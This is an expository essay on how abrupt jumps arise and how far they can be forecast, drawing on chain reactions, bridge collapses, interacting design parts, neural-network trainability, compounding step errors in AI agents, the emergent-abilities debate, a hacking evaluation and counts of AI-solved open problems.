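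Forecasts made before construction were much less accurate. The team had underestimated k from measurements on thirty smaller piles. The full-size pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. An error that large would endanger anyone who relied on the early forecast and stopped measuring.

On 2 December the team pulled a neutron-absorbing control rod out of the pile in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, at levels Fermi had calculated. After the last step the count kept climbing, and the team let the reaction run for 28 minutes. With all the absorbers removed, k was only about 1.0006, so the number of neutrons would double roughly every 1,160 generations. A small share of the neutrons also emerge after a delay, which slows the reaction enough for people to control it. With one rod a centimetre past the critical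 position, the intensity took about four hours to double.

A bomb has a much higher k, and its chain reaction does not depend on the delayed neutrons. If k were 2, a single neutron would lead to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions within 80 generations, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT per unit of weight. By the same measure, Fat Man, the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. The chain reaction seems an obvious explanation for this jump, and AI Impacts argued in 2015 that a weak first bomb was impossible because nothing explodes below the critical mass. A reader objected that weak nuclear explosions are possible. A bomb made from poor material can blow itself apart early, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon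 with the power of only ten tons of TNT.

The objection is correct about total power but less correct about power per kilogram. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so even this small weapon was over 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' later page *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not directly to the chain reaction.

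The jump in power from chemical to nuclear explosives was large mostly because fission releases far more energy than chemical reactions, though the critical mass explains why the jump was not gradual. A kilogram of uranium can release about 80 million megajoules through fission, while a kilogram of TNT releases 4.6. Fat Man, weighed with its casing and other parts, released less than a thousandth of the energy that its weight in uranium could have, but that was still some 2,000 times as much per kilogram as the best chemical explosive.

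Nuclear weapons did not obviously bring a jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimates that each extra early bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with development included. TNT had cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. The comparison favors TNT, since its figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign of a large saving.

Forecasters could not have predicted the atomic bomb from the trend in explosives, but physicists had about six years' warning, from the discovery of fission in late 1938. In April 1939, published experiments showed that splitting uranium released additional neutrons and that a chain reaction might be possible. Fermi and several colleagues in the United States then agreed to delay publishing further findings, for fear of helping the Nazis, so outside forecasters lost their best evidence just as it became useful.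 Any process whose output feeds back into itself, as a chain reaction's does, can produce a similarly abrupt jump, which is one reason some people worry about AI systems that help to build their successors.

### An instability outside the tested range

Suspension bridges became much more slender in the early twentieth century. A long span needs a stiff deck, and the stiffness usually comes from a deep steel framework called a truss. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan showed that the deck and the cables carry loads together, so a long, heavy bridge needs less stiffening than engineers had thought. STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) describes how designers in the United States applied this "deflection theory" to one bridge after another.

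| Bridge | Opened | Main span (feet) | Depth of stiffening (feet) | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg | 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 | no truss | – |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 350 |

The George Washington Bridge almost doubled the record span without a truss, relying on its great weight to keep the roadway steady, and seemed to confirm the theory. An earlier article in STRUCTURE magazine (2018) gives the Golden Gate a span-to-depth ratio of 168, so the magazine's later statement that no bridge before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a ratio above 84 must be a mistake. Tacoma Narrows was twice as slender as the Golden Gate. It was also unusually narrow, with a span 72 times its width, compared with 47 times for the Golden Gate.

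Cost was one reason for the slender design. The state engineer Clark Eldridge had proposed a conventional bridge with 25-foot trusses for $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a leading expert on deflection theory, replaced the trusses with 8-foot girders, and the approved budget was $6.4 million. Three engineers who reviewed the design in 1938 admitted that its narrowness was unprecedented, but concluded from the theory that the span "could be materially increased" without harm. Another reviewer thought the design was probably sound but recommended widening it.

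The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Three engineers investigated for the federal government, and STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints their conclusions. They found that the bridge failed because the wind made it oscillate, although it could safely resist all the static forces that designers normally considered, including the steady push of the wind.

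MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* gives a simple equation for the twisting. If θ is the angle of the deck at time t and v is the wind speed, then approximately

θ″ + (b − a(v)) · θ′ + ω² · θ = 0.

Here θ′ and θ″ are the rate of twisting and its acceleration, ω sets the natural frequency, b is the bridge's own damping, and a(v) is the effect of the wind. The size of the swings changes in proportion to

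e^((a(v) − b)t/2).

In a light wind a(v) is negative, so the wind helps to damp the bridge's motion. As the wind strengthens, a(v) rises and cancels more of the damping. Once a(v) exceeds b, every swing is larger than the last. For this bridge, that happened at a wind speed of around 40 miles per hour.

The arithmetic is the same as in a chain reaction. The deck twisted 12 times a minute, or 720 times an hour. If each swing had been 1% smaller than the last, the twisting would have shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original size within an hour, and if each had been 1% larger, it would have grown to about 1,300 times that size. Other forces slow the growth of very large swings, but the deck still reached a twist of about 45 degrees each way. It broke up roughly an hour after the twisting began.

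Physics textbooks long blamed the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on resonance, in which a force pushes at the same rhythm as the object's natural motion. Green and Unruh (2006), in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge*, reject this explanation because the wind would have shed whirls of air about once a second, while the bridge twisted once every five seconds. Wind-tunnel tests made soon after the collapse had shown that the damping turned negative above a critical wind speed, which means that the motion grew instead of dying out. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, add that resonance is strongest at one particular wind speed, whereas amplification from negative damping keeps increasing as the wind gets stronger, so a stronger wind would not have saved the bridge.

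The federal engineers thought that turbulence probably caused the earlier up-and-down motion, and that a slipping cable band set off the twisting. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* says that experts still disagree about the exact cause. It adds that such twisting instabilities usually require winds of around 100 miles per hour, but that this bridge resisted twisting so weakly that one developed at a much lower speed.

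This suggests how a gradual trend could end so suddenly. Each more slender design probably lowered the critical wind speed a little. These reductions had no visible effect until the critical speed was low enough for an ordinary autumn storm to exceed it, and then the bridge collapsed.

The danger was foreseeable, at least in outline. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, the last in 1889. A few months after the collapse, the engineering professor J. K. Finch wrote that these difficulties were not new and "had simply been forgotten". According to the federal engineers, nobody had realised that wind effects known from short, light bridges could threaten such a large one.

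There were direct warnings too. The deck moved noticeably during construction, and drivers later saw the cars ahead of them disappear behind waves in the road. The Bronx–Whitestone Bridge moved in a similar way, but less. Eldridge told a newspaper that the deck's motion did not affect safety, because the centre span was designed to rise and fall by ten feet or more as the temperature changed. His answer was reasonable for vertical motion, but the bridge failed by twisting. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor testing a model in a wind tunnel, had recommended a more streamlined edge. The authorities had just ordered the steel for it when the bridge fell.

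The replacement bridge, opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep. The United States now requires wind-tunnel analysis for any bridge built with federal funds.

London's Millennium Bridge had a related problem in June 2000, when it closed within days of opening because it swayed sideways under the crowds. Green and Unruh describe this as a similar feedback, this time between the bridge and the people walking on it. When the deck moves sideways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and on average their feet push the deck further in the direction it is already moving.

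The bridge's engineers, Arup, found in tests that this push was roughly proportional to the sideways speed of the deck. Each walker therefore cancels a fixed amount of damping, p. With N walkers, the remaining damping is

b − N · p,

and the sway starts to grow when N exceeds b/p. On the northern span this happened at about 160 people. The bridge was fairly steady with slightly smaller groups, and adding about ten more people set off a strong sway. On the opening day, as many as 2,000 people had been on the whole bridge at once.

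The size of the sway gave engineers little warning, but measuring the damping could have given them more. In this model, 80 walkers cancel half the damping and 160 cancel all of it. Engineers could have measured how quickly a small sway died away with 40 and then 80 people on the span, and extended the straight line to zero damping, much as Fermi's team did with the neutron counts, but they would have needed to suspect the problem first. Researchers had reported in 1993 that crowds caused sideways sway on a Japanese footbridge, but design codes still dealt mainly with vertical movement. Arup added dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

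Scientists still debate how the crowd caused the sway. Steven Strogatz and colleagues proposed in 2005 that walkers fell into step with the bridge and so with one another. Igor Belykh and colleagues argued in 2021 that the sway can begin without walkers falling into step. In both accounts the sway starts once the crowd reaches a critical size, so which one is right matters more for preventing the problem than for recognising it.

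### Parts that depend on one another

The pile and the bridges each had one quantity that a careful observer could track as it approached a critical value. Some designs have no such quantity, because each change alters the effect of many other parts. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model in the 1980s to study this problem in evolution, and researchers have since applied it to technology.

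A design in the model has N parts, each of which comes in two versions. A part's contribution depends on its own version and on the versions of K other parts. The model assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to each combination, and the design's performance is the average of the N contributions.

Suppose an engineer changes one part. Its own contribution takes a new random value, and so do the contributions of the parts that depend on it, of which there are K on average. The other N − K − 1 contributions stay the same. Across all designs, the correlation between the performance of two designs that differ in one part is therefore

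1 − (K + 1)/N.

With N = 10, the results are:

| K | Contributions that change | Correlation | Typical change in performance | Average lead after changing one part of a design that was 0.20 above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

At K = 0 the parts work independently, as the averaging argument for smooth progress assumes. At K = 9 every part depends on every other, so a design's performance gives no information about how it would perform with a single part changed.

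The last column shows that when the starting design is good, large effects from small changes are usually harmful. At K = 9, a design that is 0.20 above average has only about a 1.4% chance of improving when one part changes. Since products on the market are mostly good designs, strong interactions between parts should produce broken prototypes more often than sudden breakthroughs.

Interactions also create dead ends. A design is a peak if no single change improves it. At K = 0 there is only one peak, and engineers can reach it by improving one part at a time. At K = 9 the expected number of peaks is 2¹⁰/11, or about 93, and most of them are well below the best. A team may be stuck on one of these for years until somebody changes several parts together. From the outside, this looks like a long plateau followed by a jump.

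The model is only a rough guide to real products, because their parts do not interact at random. The proportion of parts that a change affects matters more than the number. A product with 1,000 parts and K = 4 has a correlation of 0.995, so it changes smoothly even though every part depends on four others.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect modest interactions. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One must assemble a whole watch in a single sitting, and it falls apart if a customer interrupts him. The other builds stable units of ten parts and combines ten of these at a time into larger units. If each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption, the first watchmaker completes about 44 watches per million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while the second completes 90% of his units. Simon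 estimated that the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

Simon concluded that complex systems that survive tend to be "nearly decomposable", with strong interactions inside each unit and weak ones between units. A change in one unit then has little effect on the others. In the NK model, splitting a fully connected ten-part design into two separate modules of five reduces K from 9 to 4, which raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5 and cuts the expected number of peaks from 93 to about 28. Five modules of two parts give a correlation of 0.8 and only about four peaks.

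Modular design therefore restores much of the smoothness, but it has drawbacks. The modules must fit together, so a change to a shared connector or standard affects all of them at once. Designers also give up improvements that depend on close interaction between modules. And a module boundary blocks only the interactions that designers know about. At Tacoma Narrows, the designers treated stiffness and wind as nearly separate problems, even though the two interacted.

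Training an AI model involves strongly interacting numbers, and here small changes can decide whether training works at all. A setting called the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's numbers. In the simplest case, the loss is cw²/2, where w is the distance of a single number from its best value and c is a constant. With learning rate r, one step gives

new w = (1 − rc) · w.

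If rc is 1.99, each step multiplies the size of the error by 0.99, and training slowly succeeds. If the learning rate is 1% higher, so that rc is 2.01, each step multiplies the error by 1.01 and training fails. After 1,000 steps, the error is 21,000 times as large as at the start. This boundary is at least simple, since training succeeds exactly when the learning rate is below 2/c.

With many interacting numbers, the boundary can be far more complicated. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained a very small neural network many times while varying two settings, such as the learning rates for its two layers, and mapped which combinations made training succeed or fail. In every configuration he tested, the boundary between success and failure was fractal, meaning that new detail kept appearing as he magnified it, by a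 factor of more than ten billion.

A fractal boundary makes precision less useful. On a two-dimensional map, the share of settings within a distance ε of the boundary shrinks in proportion to

ε^(2 − D),

where D is the boundary's fractal dimension, which is 1 for an ordinary curve. If developers control their settings a million times more precisely, an ordinary boundary leaves a million times fewer settings in doubt. With D = 1.5, the number falls only a thousandfold.

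This early result came from tiny networks, and two follow-ups support parts of it. In 2024, Yizhou Liu showed that adding a simple wave to a bowl-shaped loss is enough to produce a fractal boundary, so the effect does not require a complicated network. In 2025, Bahman Torkamandi found a similarly intricate boundary when training a medium-sized language model of the same general type as commercial ones.

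In both the original result and the follow-ups, the extreme sensitivity occurs near the boundary between settings that train successfully and settings that fail. A slight change there can make a training run fail unpredictably, but the findings do not imply that it will produce a much more capable model. Developers can usually avoid these failures by lowering the learning rate, although the settings that train fastest are often close to the boundary.

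### Phase transitions and steep slopes

People often call any sudden change a phase transition, by analogy with freezing water, but physicists use the term more strictly. In most standard models, a quantity has a true jump or sharp corner at the critical point only if the system is infinitely large. In a finite system the change is smooth, though it may be extremely steep.

Random networks show the difference. Take n points and link pairs of them at random until each point has c links on average. In an infinitely large network, the largest connected cluster contains a share S of all points, where

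S = 1 − e^(−cS).

For c up to 1, the only solution is S = 0. The share is already 18% at c = 1.1 and reaches 58% at c = 1.5. The curve is continuous but has a sharp corner at c = 1, above which a cluster can span much of the network.

In a finite network, the curve bends smoothly near c = 1 instead of turning a sharp corner. At c = 1, the largest cluster typically contains a share of roughly n^(−1/3) of the points, which is about 10% in a network of 1,000 points and 1% in a network of a million. The range of c over which the change happens shrinks at the same rate. If c increases in steps of 0.01, the largest cluster's share therefore rises gradually in the smaller network and much more abruptly in the larger one.

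The number of generations plays a similar role in a chain reaction. For any fixed number of generations n, kⁿ is a smooth function of k, and the curve becomes a jump only as n goes to infinity. The Atlantic speed record did jump, because a flight either reached the other side or did not, but no physical system changed state.

These distinctions affect how much warning a forecaster can expect. Closely spaced measurements give warning of a steep but continuous change, as in the earlier S-curve example. When a change depends on meeting a qualifying requirement, the record itself shows no sign of it beforehand, however closely it is measured, so forecasters have to watch the dimension that still falls short. The same question of warning arises when AI models learn skills abruptly, which researchers often compare to a phase transition. Large systems are the hardest to monitor because their transitions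 are narrower, so a step small enough to be safe in a prototype may cross the whole transition at full scale.

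## How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

In a chain reaction, a 2% difference in k becomes enormous because it is repeated over many generations. Tasks with many steps follow the same arithmetic. If a task has n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability

pⁿ.

For a task of 50 steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the success rate from 0.5% to 61%. Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the length of chain that succeeds half the time:

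n = ln 2 / (−ln p).

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the task has a 50% chance of success when it is ln 2/(−ln p) steps long. That length is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. When errors are rare, −ln p is close to the error rate 1 − p, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

Suppose a developer releases six models, and each makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

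| Model | Step accuracy | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 5 | 98.75% | 53% | 55 |
| 6 | 99.375% | 73% | 111 |

Gains in step accuracy shrink from 10 points to 5, then to 2.5. The success rate on the 50-step task stays near zero for the first two models, reaches 8% with the third, and then climbs by roughly 20 to 25 points with each release. The length of chain keeps doubling. All three columns describe the same models, and the error rate halved each time.

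The success rate pⁿ on an n-step task is a continuous function of p, but its slope, n · pⁿ⁻¹, approaches n as p approaches 1. K in the proportionality condition therefore equals the number of steps. For a 50-step task, the slope can be up to 50 times the average slope between p = 0 and p = 1, and the maximum is higher for longer tasks.

### Do the steps really fail independently?

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that failures are unrelated, and that a single error ruins the task. If one shared cause decided all 50 steps, a model with a step accuracy of 0.90 would finish 90% of its tasks instead of 0.5%. If a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 learned to correct nine out of ten of its errors, its effective accuracy would be 0.999, and it could complete chains ten times as long.

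Some of the best data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It gave AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, a set of software and reasoning tasks and compared their success with the time people needed for each task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, so doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

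Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% lengths that are a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths, so the ratio seems to be systematically lower than predicted.

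The researcher Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and declines as the task goes on if κ is smaller. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord therefore gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

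The difference is largest for anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time and has a constant failure rate, it would complete tasks of nearly nine minutes 99% of the time. With κ = 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives task lengths at 99% reliability that are about twenty times longer, so it is unclear how reliable these agents are on short tasks.

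A curve of this kind can fall even if agents do not become more reliable as they get further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 1,000 minutes. The average success rate is 17% lower on 20-minute tasks than on 10-minute tasks, but less than 1% lower on 110-minute tasks than on 100-minute tasks, because agents already fail nearly all the difficult tasks at that length. Yet the failure rate within each task is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves METR fits, when they are no steeper than a certain slope, are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task.

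Controlled experiments can measure accuracy at each step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by the fifteenth turn. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, a model's chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

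The models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as they added more errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong.

Reasoning models have a different problem with long tasks. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each 24-step task was also the first half of a 48-step task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost more accuracy on the shared steps than Qwen3-8B did.

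Squaring the success rate on the 24-step task, as the formula does, predicts that about 76% of runs would get all 48 steps right, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% did. So pⁿ can underestimate success on a mixed set of tasks and greatly overestimate it on a single long chain. It still helps explain why small differences in reliability become large differences in what a model can finish.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, the limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each step had a constant chance of success, these lengths would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A test of single additions would hardly have separated the three models, even though GPT-5 could handle sums eighteen times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

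### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues plotted test scores against the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. On many tests the score stayed near chance across several sizes and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

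For example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores for adding three-digit numbers of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

The jump can look less dramatic when accuracy is measured per digit. Suppose an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. The largest model is also more than thirteen times the size of the middle one, or nearly four doublings. Per doubling in size, the score for whole answers rises by 6 points and then by 19, while digit accuracy rises by 19 points and then by 13, a slight slowdown. Real digits are not independent, since a carry links each one to the next, but the example shows how much of a jump the scoring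 rule can produce.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo tested this explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They took arithmetic problems on which the GPT-3 family of models seemed to improve suddenly, and rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that would have to change to make an answer correct. Measured this way, the improvement looked gradual. They also used larger sets of problems and found that the smaller models' accuracy had been above zero all along.

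A small test set can make a low success rate look like zero. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems. The tester would need about 3,000 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also made ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a strict enough rule.

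The rescored answers are the strongest part of this evidence, because only the measure changed. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, because testers tend to use exact matching for tasks such as arithmetic, which models might learn more abruptly for other reasons.

Wei replied in 2023 that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants only 38. Partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not much use, even though 37 may be closer than a wild guess. The two sides disagreed less than the word "mirage" suggests, since Wei and colleagues had warned in 2022 that exact matching could make gradual improvement look like emergence.

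A more serious objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues chose the smooth measure after seeing the results. A suitable transformation can make almost any rising curve look straight. A measure is useful for forecasting only if researchers choose it before anyone trains the larger model.

The addition example gives a rough idea of how much a better measure might have helped. A forecaster who knew only the two smaller models, and assumed that each further doubling would add the same amount to the whole-answer score, would have expected about 32% from the largest model. The same method applied to digit accuracy would have given more than 100%, or in practice a nearly perfect score. The actual score was 80%. The forecast from the graded measure is too high, but the forecaster would at least have known that the ability was coming.

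According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made such a forecast of how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, using smaller models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. It predicted the logarithm of the success rate, which suits tasks with many steps because the logarithm of pⁿ is n · ln p, or roughly −n times the error rate. If the error rate falls steadily, the logarithm rises steadily, even while the success rate is still close to zero.

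A forecaster who uses a smooth measure still has to convert it into the result people care about, and the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecaster expects a step accuracy of 98%, give or take one percentage point, the success rate on a 50-step task could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and a wrong option 34%. It scores zero on that question. If a larger model gives the correct option 34% and the same wrong option 33%, it scores full marks. But if the wrong option rises to 36%, the larger model still scores zero. Schaeffer and other colleagues reported in 2024 that this is one reason such scores are difficult to predict, since a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

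Some jumps remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, plots test results against training loss instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when scored with continuous measures. Pass-or-fail scoring cannot explain that pattern. One possible explanation is an abrupt change inside the model during training.

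In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published data on how test scores change as models grow. They found that scores improved along a predictable curve in 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup of an experiment could also change the pattern completely.

The other 61% is not a rate of sudden jumps, because some of those scores were noisy and others got worse with size or rose and fell. The figure also comes from fairly small research models and may not hold for the largest ones. Still, it suggests that a smooth curve of training loss does not reliably predict a specific ability.

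Part of the disagreement is about the word "emergence". Krakauer and colleagues argue that it should refer to a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of the whole system, and that this need not appear suddenly. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the debate over measures misses the point for a similar reason, but concludes that the abilities of language models are emergent. On either view, whether a curve is smooth or jumps does not settle whether an ability is emergent. A forecaster can leave that question open, because the practical problem is whether earlier models can be used to predict later ones.

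### When only a pass counts

Both sides of the dispute can accept that a jump in a pass-or-fail score is real to anyone who needs a pass. A password with one wrong character does not work, however many others are right. The smooth curve in the underlying measure explains why the jump happened and may help to predict it, but does not make its effects gradual.

Other tasks reward partial success, so the right measure depends on how people will use the result. If an editor will read a translation anyway, one with three mistakes is nearly as useful as a perfect one, and an exact-match score would exaggerate the importance of the last few corrections.

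It also depends on whether the agent can keep trying. If anyone can recognise a success at once and failures do no harm, the agent can repeat the task until it succeeds. At a success rate of about 0.5% it needs about 194 attempts on average, and at 61% it needs fewer than two. The apparent jump from failure to success is then a fall in cost by a factor of more than a hundred, and a rich user could have bought the result earlier. If failures are dangerous or hard to detect, repeated attempts do not help, and the relevant measure is the success rate on the first attempt.

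A stricter pass mark may delay progress without changing its pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that, in METR's data, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time doubled every 204 days, and the length at which they succeed half the time doubled every 207. The 80% lengths were four to six times shorter, so someone who needed 80% reliability had to wait roughly 14 to 17 months longer for agents that could handle tasks of the same length.

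### The Institute's simulated network

A recent test of hacking ability produced about as sharp a jump as a pass-or-fail measure can show. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the Institute built to be harder than its earlier ones, with stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to compromise the network. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run without human help.

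Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The Institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

These results do not show how much the underlying ability changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack takes 50 steps and that GPT-5.6 Sol made ten attempts. Allowing a 5% chance of error in each case, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and eleven successes out of eleven with one as low as 76%. By the pⁿ formula, those rates correspond to step accuracies of 97.3% and 99.5%. A fivefold fall in errors per step would therefore be enough to move from failing every attempt to succeeding in all of them.

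The models may also have learned something new. According to Constantin, the Institute saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. This is some evidence of a real change in how the models work, but an agent may also begin to behave this way because it now gets far enough to need to. A record of how far each model got before failing would help separate the two explanations.

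Pass rates are equally uninformative once every model passes. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate was no better than GPT-6 Astra's, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168. A test with a single pass mark can therefore miss progress made before any model passes or after they all do.

The result also depends on the test conditions. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions are more restricted. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A defended company would be a harder target. But within one generation, the models went from never breaking into this network unaided to always doing so.

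Even within computer security, the apparent pace of change depends on the measure. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that databases of known software vulnerabilities have been growing much faster than databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. After a flaw is discovered, several more things have to happen before it does any damage.

### Counting solved problems

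Mathematics is almost purely pass or fail, since a proof with a gap is not yet a proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results from AI, 32 were resolved. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

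The rate at which these problems are solved has almost certainly changed. The count reached 32 in six months, sixteen times the earlier record for a full year. It also measures something mathematicians care about, because a theorem stays proved regardless of what produced the proof.

The number of open problems an AI system has solved is a weak guide to how suddenly its ability improved. A list of open problems contains only those that people have failed to solve, so a system can improve for years without solving any of them. Suppose that the difficulty of problems can be measured on a scale, that mathematicians have solved everything below 100, and that the open problems are spread evenly above that. An AI system that starts at 50 and gains 10 points a year solves no open problem for five years. After that it solves them at a steady rate, so the slope of the count changes sharply even though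 the system's ability improved by the same amount every year.

The number of solutions also depends on how many problems people try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines a batch of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. It classed 63% of these results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed, and another 27% as solutions to special cases. If OpenAI had posed only 400 similar problems, the same model would have produced about 37 results, and the release would have looked far less dramatic.

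A count of solved problems without this denominator therefore mixes ability with effort. This especially affects the top 100, because AI companies have good reasons to direct their computing power at famous problems. *Q* calls the rate of solutions from existing lists a crude measure of how much discovery has accelerated. However, Leech and colleagues note that results in the October batch took an average of only about three hours of ordinary computing each, so enormous effort per problem cannot explain that batch.

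Only 78 of the model's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which a lucky search can sometimes find. This suggests that the model had a fairly broad ability to prove things, though it does not show how fast that ability had grown.

Easier tests did give some warning. A few years earlier, as djbinder recalls, people were mocking language models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. In November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Someone who tracked only famous open problems would have seen almost no progress until 2026.

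## Abrupt learning of single skills during AI training

Graded measures remove the jumps that pass-or-fail scoring creates, but some jumps may remain because the model itself learns abruptly. A single training run is a good place to look for them because developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to find out when a skill first appeared.

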